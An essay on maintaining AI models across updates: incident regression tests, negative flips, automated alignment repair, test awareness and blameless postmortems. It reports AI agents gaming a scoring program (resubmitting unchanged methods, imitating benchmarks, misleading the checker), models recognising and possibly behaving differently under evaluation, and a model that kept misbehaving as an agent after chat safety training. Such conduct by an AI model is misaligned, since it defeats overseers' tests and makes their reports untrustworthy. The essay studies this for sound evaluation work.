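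An instruction in the prompt is just as quick but doesn't change the model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, users first noticed GPT-5.5's goblins when they ran the model in OpenClaw, a separate tool for autonomous agents. A line in Codex's prompt presumably has no effect in a tool that supplies its own prompt. Even Codex users can remove the line, since OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. This is harmless with goblins, but it would be a serious weakness if the instruction were there to stop a model from deleting files.

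Filtering has to separate a tic from ordinary use of the same words. A filter that removed every mention of an animal would have removed the mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate, while one that looked only for goblins and gremlins would have missed the tic's use of pigeons. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that careful filtering can have few side effects. Removing the identified examples preserved all the capabilities tested, whereas swapping the labels was more effective but modestly reduced capabilities at larger scale.

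Further training can reach every product without waiting for a new model, but it can also suppress good behavior that resembles the fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer because the user objects without offering new information and correcting a wrong answer after the user supplies evidence. Training a model not to give in can reduce both behaviors. This would look like a complete success on a test that contained only unjustified objections, so the team needs contrast cases in which the user is right, just as a test for flattery needs people who deserve praise.

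### Answers the old model got right

A repair can also have side effects unrelated to the fault. Researchers study these as negative flips, cases that an old model got right and a new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues used the term for image classifiers. If one of their two equally accurate classifiers had replaced the other, about 5.2% of the images would have been negative flips, and about as many would have flipped from wrong to right.

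Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in small language models that classify text. When they updated a BERT model in various ways, at least 1.98% of all cases became negative flips, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point for training, turned between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases into negative flips. They also explained that unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time, don't carry over to neural networks because nobody can divide such a network into parts that each do one understandable job.

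Recent chat models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the update and the benchmark, the new model got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the cases the old model got right. These shares look much worse than Xie and colleagues' partly because Sheng and Lu divide by only the cases the old model got right, while Xie and colleagues divide by all cases.

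Qwen 3, for example, got 365 of the 1,245 questions wrong that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. That is 29.3% of the old model's correct answers but 12.2% of all 3,000 questions. The overall score still rose by 2.1 percentage points, because the new model correctly answered about 430 questions that the old one had missed. The 55.2% comes from a difficult mathematics benchmark on which the old version of Mistral had solved only 449 problems.

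For a suite of incident tests, the more useful figure is the share of the old model's correct answers that became wrong, because the old model should pass every test once it has been repaired. If 200 incident tests each contained one question and behaved like the MMLU-Pro questions, about 59 would start to fail after an update like Qwen's. At a rate of 2.6%, about five would. Behavior that a developer has deliberately trained may well be more stable than answers to exam questions, but these experiments didn't measure that.

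Sheng and Lu ran each model only once per question, always choosing the most probable token, so some of their flips may be close calls. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times with random sampling. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Yet by his count, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and Qwen 3 on 12.7%. For the Llama models, single runs missed 42% of the changes he considered reliable, and 25% of the changes they flagged were not reliable.

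Cacioli's threshold is probably too low for some questions. He counts a change as reliable if the number of correct answers out of ten changes by about two. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, chance alone will produce a difference at least that large in about 50% of comparisons. This matters less for Qwen, where half of the reliable changes were nine answers or more. The questions that changed for Qwen had little to do with the ones that changed for Llama. Llama became worse at physics and Qwen at law, so a team can't use one update to predict which tests the next will break.

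Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from signs such as the new model's confidence, but no sign worked best for every task and update. They then tried a partial rollback, in which software sends the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. In three trials, choosing those questions by how far the two versions differed recovered 27% to 31% of the lost answers. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, because sending a question back also lost any improvement the new model had made on it.

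Developers can also train the new model to avoid negative flips. Yan and colleagues did this by rewarding it for matching the old model's output, with extra weight on images the old model had labeled correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Xie and colleagues reduced negative flips by about a third with a similar method. This is probably the closest training comes to the way software inherits old code. The method requires knowing which old answers were right, though, which is much harder for a conversation about a restaurant than for a photograph of a dog.

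Graders change between versions too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured five version updates of language models that score student essays. Agreement with human raters rose after two updates and fell after two, and the result for the other was inconclusive. All five updates changed how severely the model graded. A team that updates its grader should therefore regrade the old model's answers with the new grader before comparing model versions.

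### Automated repair

If finding a repair takes many attempts, a developer might have AI agents make them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this with ten kinds of unwanted behavior:

- giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with a disguised harmful request
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
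- taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage
- saying something it privately knows to be false when under pressure
- making claims that a given source doesn't support
- letting a person's demographic group influence an answer
- revealing or misusing personal information
- exploiting a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- answering confidently instead of admitting what it doesn't know

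For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's work. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.

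Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The combined score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, found by multiplying the shares and taking the corresponding root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. This scoring discourages repairs that work on only some forms of the failure.

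To measure side effects, they tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches serious damage, but a small loss can pass because the intervals still overlap. It would also miss harm to abilities the tests don't cover, such as accepting a justified correction.

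The agents improved the combined score for all ten failures, and the best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also held for almost every failure in conversations of up to five turns with Anthropic's testing tool Petri. These are good checks against a repair that only fits its test, and Petri is the strongest because nobody used its results to choose the methods.

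When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, however, the result did not generalize. This is direct evidence against repairing a model until it passes a single incident test. A developer needs several tests that provoke the failure in different ways, and held-out variants.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck.

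Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. Others made training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the program that checked their proposals. No cheating attempt became one of the reported methods, but developers should look for cheating whenever a person or an agent can run a test as often as they like.

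In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together without making any significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet had been optimizing for that audit, so the small gap does not show that it had nearly matched Anthropic's training in general.

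All of this depends on someone having already described the failure and built benchmarks for it. The goblins had no benchmarks when they appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest developing a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test that agents could use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general concern that much AI safety research involves judgments that are hard to check, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor the people supervising them notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce this risk for the ten failures, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

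Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until someone tests this, a developer can't assume that a model repaired this way will stay repaired through its next round of training.

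## What a growing collection of incident tests can and cannot show

Suppose a developer has repaired 200 incidents, kept a test for each, and trained a new model that passes them all. This may not be strong evidence of a good model, because of what Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called the pesticide paradox: every method of finding or preventing bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the same method can't catch. As developers remove the faults that their tests can detect, the tests find fewer and fewer. Beizer added that programmers learn from feedback and stop making the mistakes that the tests reveal, so a test suite loses effectiveness faster when the feedback is better.

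A regression test that always passes can still be useful, because the old fault may return. But the developer learns very little about other faults from a pass.

### How SQLite looks for new bugs

SQLite's developers add a test for every bug they fix, but they now use most of their testing computation for fuzzing. They say fuzzing became useful in 2014 with the release of American Fuzzy Lop, which records the path each input takes through the code, keeps the inputs that reach new paths, and alters those further. SQLite's own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, alters the query and the database file at the same time. It runs constantly on about 16 processor cores and tries about 400 cases a second on each, or roughly 550 million a day in total.

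Fuzzers also find fewer bugs over time. OSS-Fuzz no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, though it occasionally finds one in new code, and reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped since the developers began using dbsqlfuzz. The researcher Manuel Rigger still found many bugs with a fuzzer that could detect wrong answers, while most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar faults.

The developers keep a few thousand of the billions of fuzzed inputs and rerun them with their routine tests. They always keep the inputs that exposed a bug, so fuzzing continues to add regression tests.

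SQLite is also a mild example of a product that fits its tests. Its developers require tests that exercise every branch of the core code in both directions. This discourages defensive checks for situations that should never arise, because no test can trigger them. Those checks help against the damaged inputs that fuzzers produce, so code that does well on branch coverage tends to do worse under fuzzing, and vice versa.

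### Training on the test and choosing by its score

A language model can fit its tests much more closely. Engineers may include the reported conversation in the examples they use to train the fix, or a user may post it online and the developer may later collect it for pretraining. Exact copies are easy to search for, but a close copy, such as the restaurant conversation set in a café instead, is much harder to find.

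Training a model on prompts similar to those in a test can be enough to make the test misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and begun to misbehave in other ways. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. It might well have passed a collection of incident tests built only from saved chats.

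Test settings also matter. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. He then asked it questions such as whether it would accept being stopped. With reasoning on, the model answered much like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan found this in only one reasoning model, but his advice to test with reasoning both on and off is easy to follow.

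A score can mislead even if no test prompt has entered the training data. Suppose a developer runs ten candidate versions 300 times each, and all of them flatter people in 2% of answers to the test prompts. Each will fail six times on average, but the best of the ten will typically fail only two or three times, by luck. If the developer releases that version, it will seem to have a failure rate of 1% or less.

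Running the chosen version again on the same prompts would correct for luck, but only new prompts can show whether it is better on other prompts too. The more often a developer uses the same prompts to choose among versions, the more likely it is that the improvement is limited to those prompts.

### Models that recognize a test

A test also loses meaning if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction seemed to arise naturally. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 50% for a model that guessed.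 It ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations. The model labeled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the evaluations were easy to recognize because they contained signs such as exam-style questions.

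A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise reason about whether it is being tested. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. But Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

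Replaying real conversations seems to make a test harder for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond to real conversations in a simulation, the model classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as in live use.

### No failures on the old cases and 8% on new ones

Suppose engineers use 100 prompts to fix a model's flattery, and the new version passes all 100. On 200 held-out variants it fails 16 times, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. If the true failure rate on the original prompts were also 8%, the chance of passing all 100 would be only about 1 in 4,000, so luck doesn't explain the difference. If the failure-rate limit for this class of incident is 1%, the version isn't ready.

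Whether the repair was too narrow depends on how often the old version failed on the same prompts.

| Old version on the original prompts | Old version on the variants | Failures on the variants that the repair removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | About 60% |
| 20% | 8% | None that the test could detect |
| 20% | 40% | About 80% |

In the second row, the repair seems to have worked only on the prompts the engineers used. In the third row, the repair carried over well to the variants, but they are harder than the original prompts. The team therefore has to run the old version on both sets before it can explain the 8%. It also can't conclude that 8% of real users will encounter flattery, because someone wrote the variants to provoke it.

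Once the engineers read the 16 failures and train against them, the variants are no longer held out. The team can add them to the ordinary collection, but it needs new held-out variants to judge the next repair.

### What passing every test proves

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish two aims of testing. In debug testing, people look for faults to remove. In operational testing, they sample inputs in the proportions that real users will send, to estimate how often the program will fail. Incident tests are debug tests, and fixing every failure they reveal gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the product has become.

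For example, 200 repaired failures might each have affected one conversation in 10 million, or one in 50,000 together. An unknown failure that affects one in 1,000 would affect 50 times as many conversations as all 200 did, and the model could still pass every test.

Frankl and colleagues found cases in which each kind of testing led to the more reliable program, so their analysis is no reason to give up debug testing. They also counted only how often failures happen, not how serious they are, so a test that checks whether an agent deletes a user's files may be worth keeping however rare that failure is. However, they assumed that a repair adds no new failures, which is optimistic for ordinary code and more so for a retrained model.

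OpenAI's prompts that had made earlier models misbehave resemble a collection of incident tests, and they were a poor guide to real use (see the section on failure rates). Williams and colleagues also used past releases to convert scores on these prompts into forecasts of real failure rates. Simulated deployment gave closer forecasts than these converted scores did in six of nine categories, including all four in which the real rate had changed by at least half. Nine categories are too few to be conclusive, but the result is what we would expect from Frankl and colleagues' argument.

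### The case for one test per incident

Meyer, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, says that every failed run must produce a test that stays in the collection permanently, because corrected faults often return. He also says that even 10 million runs are a tiny part of what could happen, and that a pass is relevant to quality only if the program used to fail that test. Incident tests meet this condition because each comes from a known failure.

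The case for keeping incident tests is in one way stronger for language models than for SQLite, because a repair to one model may not carry over to the next. The goblins came back in GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found their cause. Tests also help preserve a company's commitments. If it has told users that its agent will no longer delete files it was told to leave alone, engineers who join two years later can test for that without having heard of the incident. If a new version fails, somebody has to repair it, delay it or sign off on releasing it anyway.

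Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* proposed such a collection in January 2026 for fields like health care and clinical research. It is a small, frozen set of cases that covers the product's main tasks and failures already seen. The team reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method, or a large part of the documents changes. The wording of an answer may change, but the new version must not weaken a refusal or introduce a factual error. Zhou also wants organizations to decide beforehand which results will block a release.

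Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. It separates capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which should stay close to 100%. Once an agent can reliably do a difficult task, that task can move into the regression collection.

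The main argument against writing one test per incident is that complaints then determine what the collection covers. Ten complaints about reckless investments would produce ten tests about money and none about medication. Flattery that users enjoy may produce no test, because they are unlikely to complain about it. A developer can partly address this by recording every incident but organizing tests by type of failure, so that ten similar complaints lead to one well-designed test that includes cases on subjects nobody has complained about.

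### A test for every potential failure

After OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, critics demanded an evaluation for every potential failure, and at least one for everything in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it.

The demand about the Model Spec is reasonable, because the document is finite and the company wrote it. Meeting the demand would also make up for a weakness of incident tests. Meyer points out that a program can generate tests from a specification, but deriving a specification from tests takes human effort.

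Covering every combination of circumstances is much harder. With 50 principles, 20 subjects, five kinds of user and three product settings, there are 15,000 combinations. Running each 300 times takes 4.5 million runs, which would cost about $135,000 at three cents a run, the cost in Bhardwaj's experiments. A large company could afford that for an important release. For long agent tasks at $5 a run, the same number of runs would cost $22.5 million.

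Even then, the tests would cover only the failures somebody had thought of, and nobody would have thought to test for goblins or calculator hacking. A developer therefore also needs ways to find failures it hasn't imagined.

There is no agreed way to tell when a collection of incident tests is large enough. SQLite's developers can check that their tests reach every branch of the core code. Huo and colleagues note that there is no accepted equivalent for agents, partly because code coverage doesn't capture an agent's choices about tools and steps.

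### Finding what the collection misses

Developers have several ways to look for failures that their incident tests don't cover.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated deployment | Estimates of how often failures occur in ordinary use | Misses very rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Exploratory testing | Serious failures that ordinary conversations rarely provoke | Doesn't measure how often users will meet them |
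| Gradual rollout | Failures that depend on the live software or on how users react | Exposes some users to the failure |
| Monitoring | Failures that nobody foresaw | Finds a failure only after it has reached users |

Simulated deployment is the closest thing to Frankl and colleagues' operational testing. It can also find new kinds of failure, because OpenAI has an automated auditor read the simulated answers. Williams and colleagues say this method would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common.

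Agents are harder to simulate because their actions can change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used one model to imitate the tools and another to compare real runs with simulated ones. The second model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the first model was given more information, including the original conversation, a matching copy of the code and a database of past tool responses.

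Outsiders usually can't see a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need to know how models behave in realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. This is accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, at least in ordinary chat.

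Exploratory testers deliberately look for problems, and Zhou suggests that they turn some of what they find into regression tests. SQLite's developers do the same with problems found by fuzzing. A fuzzer can usually detect a crash by itself, but a person has to decide whether a chatbot's strange answer is a failure.

For the release, Zhou suggests first running the new system beside the existing one and recording its answers without acting on them. The team can then give it to a few users, with stopping conditions set in advance. A small rollout can easily miss rare failures. If a product has a million conversations a day and 1% of them go to the new version, a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will appear about once every ten days. Comparing user satisfaction between the old and new versions may not reveal flattery either, because users may prefer the version that flatters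 them.

Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from users' responses. This should work well when a user objects to something the model did, but it is less likely to work for the woman with the restaurant, who may have thanked the chatbot for its encouragement.

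### Adding, merging and retiring tests

A collection that only grows will eventually contain duplicates, broken tests and tests of products that no longer exist. These rules would keep it manageable:

- Add a test only after the faulty version has failed it. Record the failure class, the limit, the settings and an owner, and include cases in which the opposite behavior is right. Anthropic found that testing only whether a model searches the web when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything.
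- Check that two people who know the subject would independently give the same verdict, as Anthropic advises. Read some transcripts as well, because the grader may be at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and 95% after people had corrected faults in the grading and tasks and given the model a less restrictive setup.
- Merge tests that share a failure class, a limit and a level of harm. Keep the original conversations as cases within the merged test, and report their results separately so that the average doesn't hide them.
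- Don't retire a test just because every version passes it. OpenSSH's old flaw came back after 14 years. Run such a test less often instead.
- Retire a test when the product no longer has the feature, or when the company has deliberately changed its policy. Record the reason and who approved it.
- Replace the prompts when they have leaked into training data, and replace held-out variants once engineers have used them for a repair.

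The team should also compare each new incident with the collection. If the incident belongs to a class whose test the model had passed, that test was too narrow or has worn out. If it belongs to no existing class, the collection has a gap. Beizer similarly recommended keeping organized statistics on bugs, because a team without them can't know how worn out its tests are.

### The cost as the collection grows

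SQLite's developers can run hundreds of thousands of tests in a few minutes. Incident tests on a language model require computation and time for people to read flagged answers. The estimates below use the same prices as before, three cents for a short run and $5 for a long agent task. They assume the grader wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers and a person needs one minute to check each flag.

| Collection | Runs per version | Cost with short runs | Cost with agent tasks | Reading time |
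|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, 300 runs each | 30,000 | $900 | $150,000 | 15 hours |
| 500 tests, 300 runs each | 150,000 | $4,500 | $750,000 | 75 hours |
| 500 tests merged into 60 classes, 1,000 runs each | 60,000 | $1,800 | $300,000 | 30 hours |
| 500 tests, 10 runs each | 5,000 | $150 | $25,000 | 2.5 hours |

Reading a long agent run takes more than a minute, so the estimated reading time is too low for those runs. Even for short conversations, a team that ran all 500 tests 300 times on 100 versions a year would spend $450,000 on computation and 7,500 hours on reading, which is full-time work for about four people. If the collection grows by 100 tests a year, the total computation and reading over five years is about 15 times that of the first year.

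The team could instead run the ten-run check on all 100 versions and the 60 merged classes on ten release candidates. With short runs, this would cost about $33,000 and take about 550 hours a year. The ten-run check would reliably catch only large regressions. If a failure rate rose to 25%, ten runs would show at least one failure 94% of the time, but at a rate of 1%, only about 10% of the time. For long agent tasks, the same plan would cost $5.5 million a year, so most teams would have to save the repeated runs for the incidents that could do the most harm.

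## What a blameless postmortem is and whether it works

The people who wrote, approved and released a change know much of what a team needs to learn about how a failure got through, but they may have good reasons to keep it to themselves. A blameless postmortem is an attempt to remove those reasons.

### Allspaw's argument

The best-known argument for blameless postmortems in software is a 2012 essay by John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy. He later reposted it on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

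He argues that punishment makes further failures more likely. Engineers who expect it have a reason to leave out details the company needs: what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the sequence of events. Without these details, nobody learns what made the failure possible, so the same conditions stay in place for the next engineer.

Allspaw also thinks that punishing engineers leads to more errors, and so to more punishment. After a punishment, engineers trust their managers less and say less about their work. Managers then know less about how people actually do the job, and engineers hear less about hidden dangers.

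The first step is the most convincing. Software keeps records of commands and code changes, so engineers can rarely hide what they did, but no log shows what they expected a command to do. The last step is weaker. Allspaw says that a lack of understanding "all but guarantees" a repeat, yet a company can punish somebody and still fix the bug. He also has to show that the information is worth more than the lost deterrence. Threats do little to prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making, but they may well discourage an engineer from deliberately skipping a review. The essay has no data on either effect.

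Allspaw denies that blamelessness frees people from accountability. Engineers at Etsy must fully explain their mistakes and help prevent future ones, and he finds that most do so willingly when they feel safe. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that some email the whole company about their mistakes so that others don't repeat them.

### Why the action made sense

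Allspaw took much of this from Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in aviation. *The Field Guide to Human Error* (Dekker, 2017) contrasts an old view, in which human error causes accidents, with a new one, in which human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. An investigator who takes the new view tries to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

The new view has a long history. Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* describes research from 1947 by Fitts and Jones. They found that pilots confused the flap and landing gear handles because the two looked and felt alike and were in the same place, a problem that telling pilots to be more careful would not have fixed.

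Dekker's main example is the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the cargo hold. Mechanics at a contractor had left off the safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. The written instructions told them to fit a cap on any generator that was not "expended", meaning used up. The generators they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, but many could still fire. Seventy-two people worked on the job over several weeks, some of them Spanish speakers following instructions in technical English, and there were no caps at the site. An investigator who asks how the job looked to the mechanics will find the confusing instructions and the missing caps, which the company can fix, while one who asks why they were careless will probably just recommend discipline.

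This way of thinking depends on the principle of local rationality. According to EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety*, people's actions make sense to them given what they want, how they read the situation and what they are paying attention to. Allspaw adds that they wouldn't have acted that way otherwise. This is nearly true by definition, and it applies equally to an engineer who skips the tests to go home early. Local rationality is a good rule for investigations, but it can't show that anyone is innocent.

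The idea of a just culture is supposed to deal with such cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers incident reporting in civil aviation, defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but also does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

An investigator's questions can also steer people toward blame. In Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), Allspaw criticizes the Five Whys, a popular method in which the investigator asks why a failure happened, then asks why that cause occurred, and so on. In his example, a server failed because an engineer used part of the software incorrectly. The engineer didn't know how to use it because a manager had not trained new engineers thoroughly. Each answer leads to only one further question,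 and the last answer is somebody's shortcomings.

Allspaw would ask how the engineer went about the work, including what tests or reviews had made them confident in the code, whether they had used similar code before, and whether they were short of time. He recommends letting people tell their story before they see any logs, repeating it back to check it, and then going through the critical moments one at a time. For example, the engineers who removed Anthropic's sampling workaround in 2025 believed they had already fixed the bug it was there for. Asking them why they removed a safeguard would miss that, because they thought it was no longer needed.

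The choice between asking "why" and asking "how" probably matters less than Allspaw suggests, since his own 2012 essay asks why an action made sense. Avoiding questions that assume a conclusion is more important.

### Google's procedure

Google's teams decide in advance which events trigger a postmortem, so they don't have to argue after an outage about whether it deserves one. Anyone with a stake in the service can also request a postmortem for other events.

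In a later workbook, Google uses a real outage to show what a postmortem should contain. A team was taking a rack of servers out of service. The automated process erased the disks as intended, but a later step failed, so the team ran the process again. This time, the software's list of active machines in the rack was empty because the first run had already dealt with them. A bug made the next step treat the empty list as having no filter, and within minutes it had erased every server of that type in the world. Few users noticed, because Google's main data centers took over the traffic while staff spent two days reinstalling the machines.

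Google compares the real postmortem with an example of a bad one. The bad version holds one engineer solely responsible, mentions "careless ignorance" and came out four months late. Its only preventive action is to make humans less error-prone. The real postmortem was ready within a week and blames nobody. It gives figures for the damage, explains the technical terms and links to the data behind its conclusions.

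The real version's action items are also much more specific. Each has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a checkable result. One adds an alert when more than a certain share of machines is out of service. Another forbids any single operation from affecting servers across certain boundaries, which would limit the damage from bugs that nobody has found yet. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney and Beyer, 2017) says that every postmortem needs at least one action to mitigate future incidents and one to prevent them. If an outage had several causes, the plan should address each.

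Senior engineers review each draft to check that it includes the important data, a full impact assessment and a deep enough analysis of the causes, and that the bug fixes have the right priority. Google keeps thousands of postmortems, going back to 2009, in a database its employees can search. New engineers reenact old incidents with help from the person who led the original response.

Google also rewards people publicly. An engineer whose release had taken down a critical service for four minutes described the incident at a company meeting, and Google says he received two bonuses and a huge round of applause for undoing the release quickly. That was an easy case, since he had handled the problem well. We would learn more about the culture from how Google treated an engineer who took four hours to notice.

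### What Google's postmortems show about causes

Google's standard template has fields for the trigger and the root cause, so the company can count them. In the case of the erased servers, the second run of the process was the trigger, and the bug in handling an empty list was at least part of the root cause. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives these triggers for a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

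| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Release of new software | 37% |
| Release of new settings | 31% |
| Change in user behavior | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

Google's own releases of software and settings triggered 68% of these outages. Luu, in *Reading postmortems*, reviewed what other companies had published and found that configuration errors were the most common cause of severe outages.

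Software was the largest category of root cause, at 41.35% of the outages. Failures of the development process accounted for 20.23%, complex system behaviors for 16.90%, deployment planning for 6.74% and network failures for 2.75%. The list omits the causes of the remaining outages, about 12%.

The figures are a good reason to release changes gradually and test them first. They don't show how risky a release is, because Google doesn't say how many releases caused no trouble. They also depend on how people filled in the template. Dekker objects to this kind of counting in aviation because the analyst's choice of label is arbitrary and may take the place of an explanation. If an engineer releases faulty settings that no test covered, one reviewer might call the cause software and another a failure of the development process. The totals suggest that each outage went into a single category, although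 serious outages usually have several causes.

### Is there a root cause?

Some of the people who did most to spread blameless postmortems think looking for a root cause is a mistake. Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that hospitals, power plants and similar systems have so many defenses that an accident requires several small failures at once, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. He thinks people single out one failure because they need something specific to blame. Allspaw applies this to websites in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012) and compares finding the root cause of a failure to finding the root cause of a success.

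Allspaw later went further and claimed that investigators construct causes rather than find them. He quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who lists reasons investigators stop looking for earlier causes. They may have reached an explanation that is familiar, one that they can fix, or one that is politically acceptable when the next one back would embarrass the organization.

The outage with the erased servers fits Cook's description well. It required a failed first run, a second run, the bug with the empty list, and the lack of a limit on how many machines the software could erase at once. But if all four conditions were necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that outage, so fixing a single cause is useful. The most useful repair is the one that would prevent the most other outages. Correcting the handling of empty lists removes one bug, while a limit on the number of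 machines also helps against unknown bugs.

Allspaw's claim that causes are constructed is too strong, because the bug was in Google's code before anyone investigated. But investigators do choose which conditions to list and when to stop looking, and Leveson's point about politics is a good reason to have others check those choices.

Cook also says that remedies often make a system more complicated and create new hidden faults. The research on bad fixes in Linux and other operating systems supports this. He adds that an identical accident was very unlikely even without the remedy, but that fits software less well, since old flaws came back in Safari and OpenSSH.

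Google has moved some way toward Cook's position. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on major outages in which no component fails. It begins with a day in 2019 when people mostly couldn't find places in Japan on Google Maps. The team wrote a thorough postmortem, but the chapter argues for also analyzing the whole system before an outage happens.

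### Blame that survives the document

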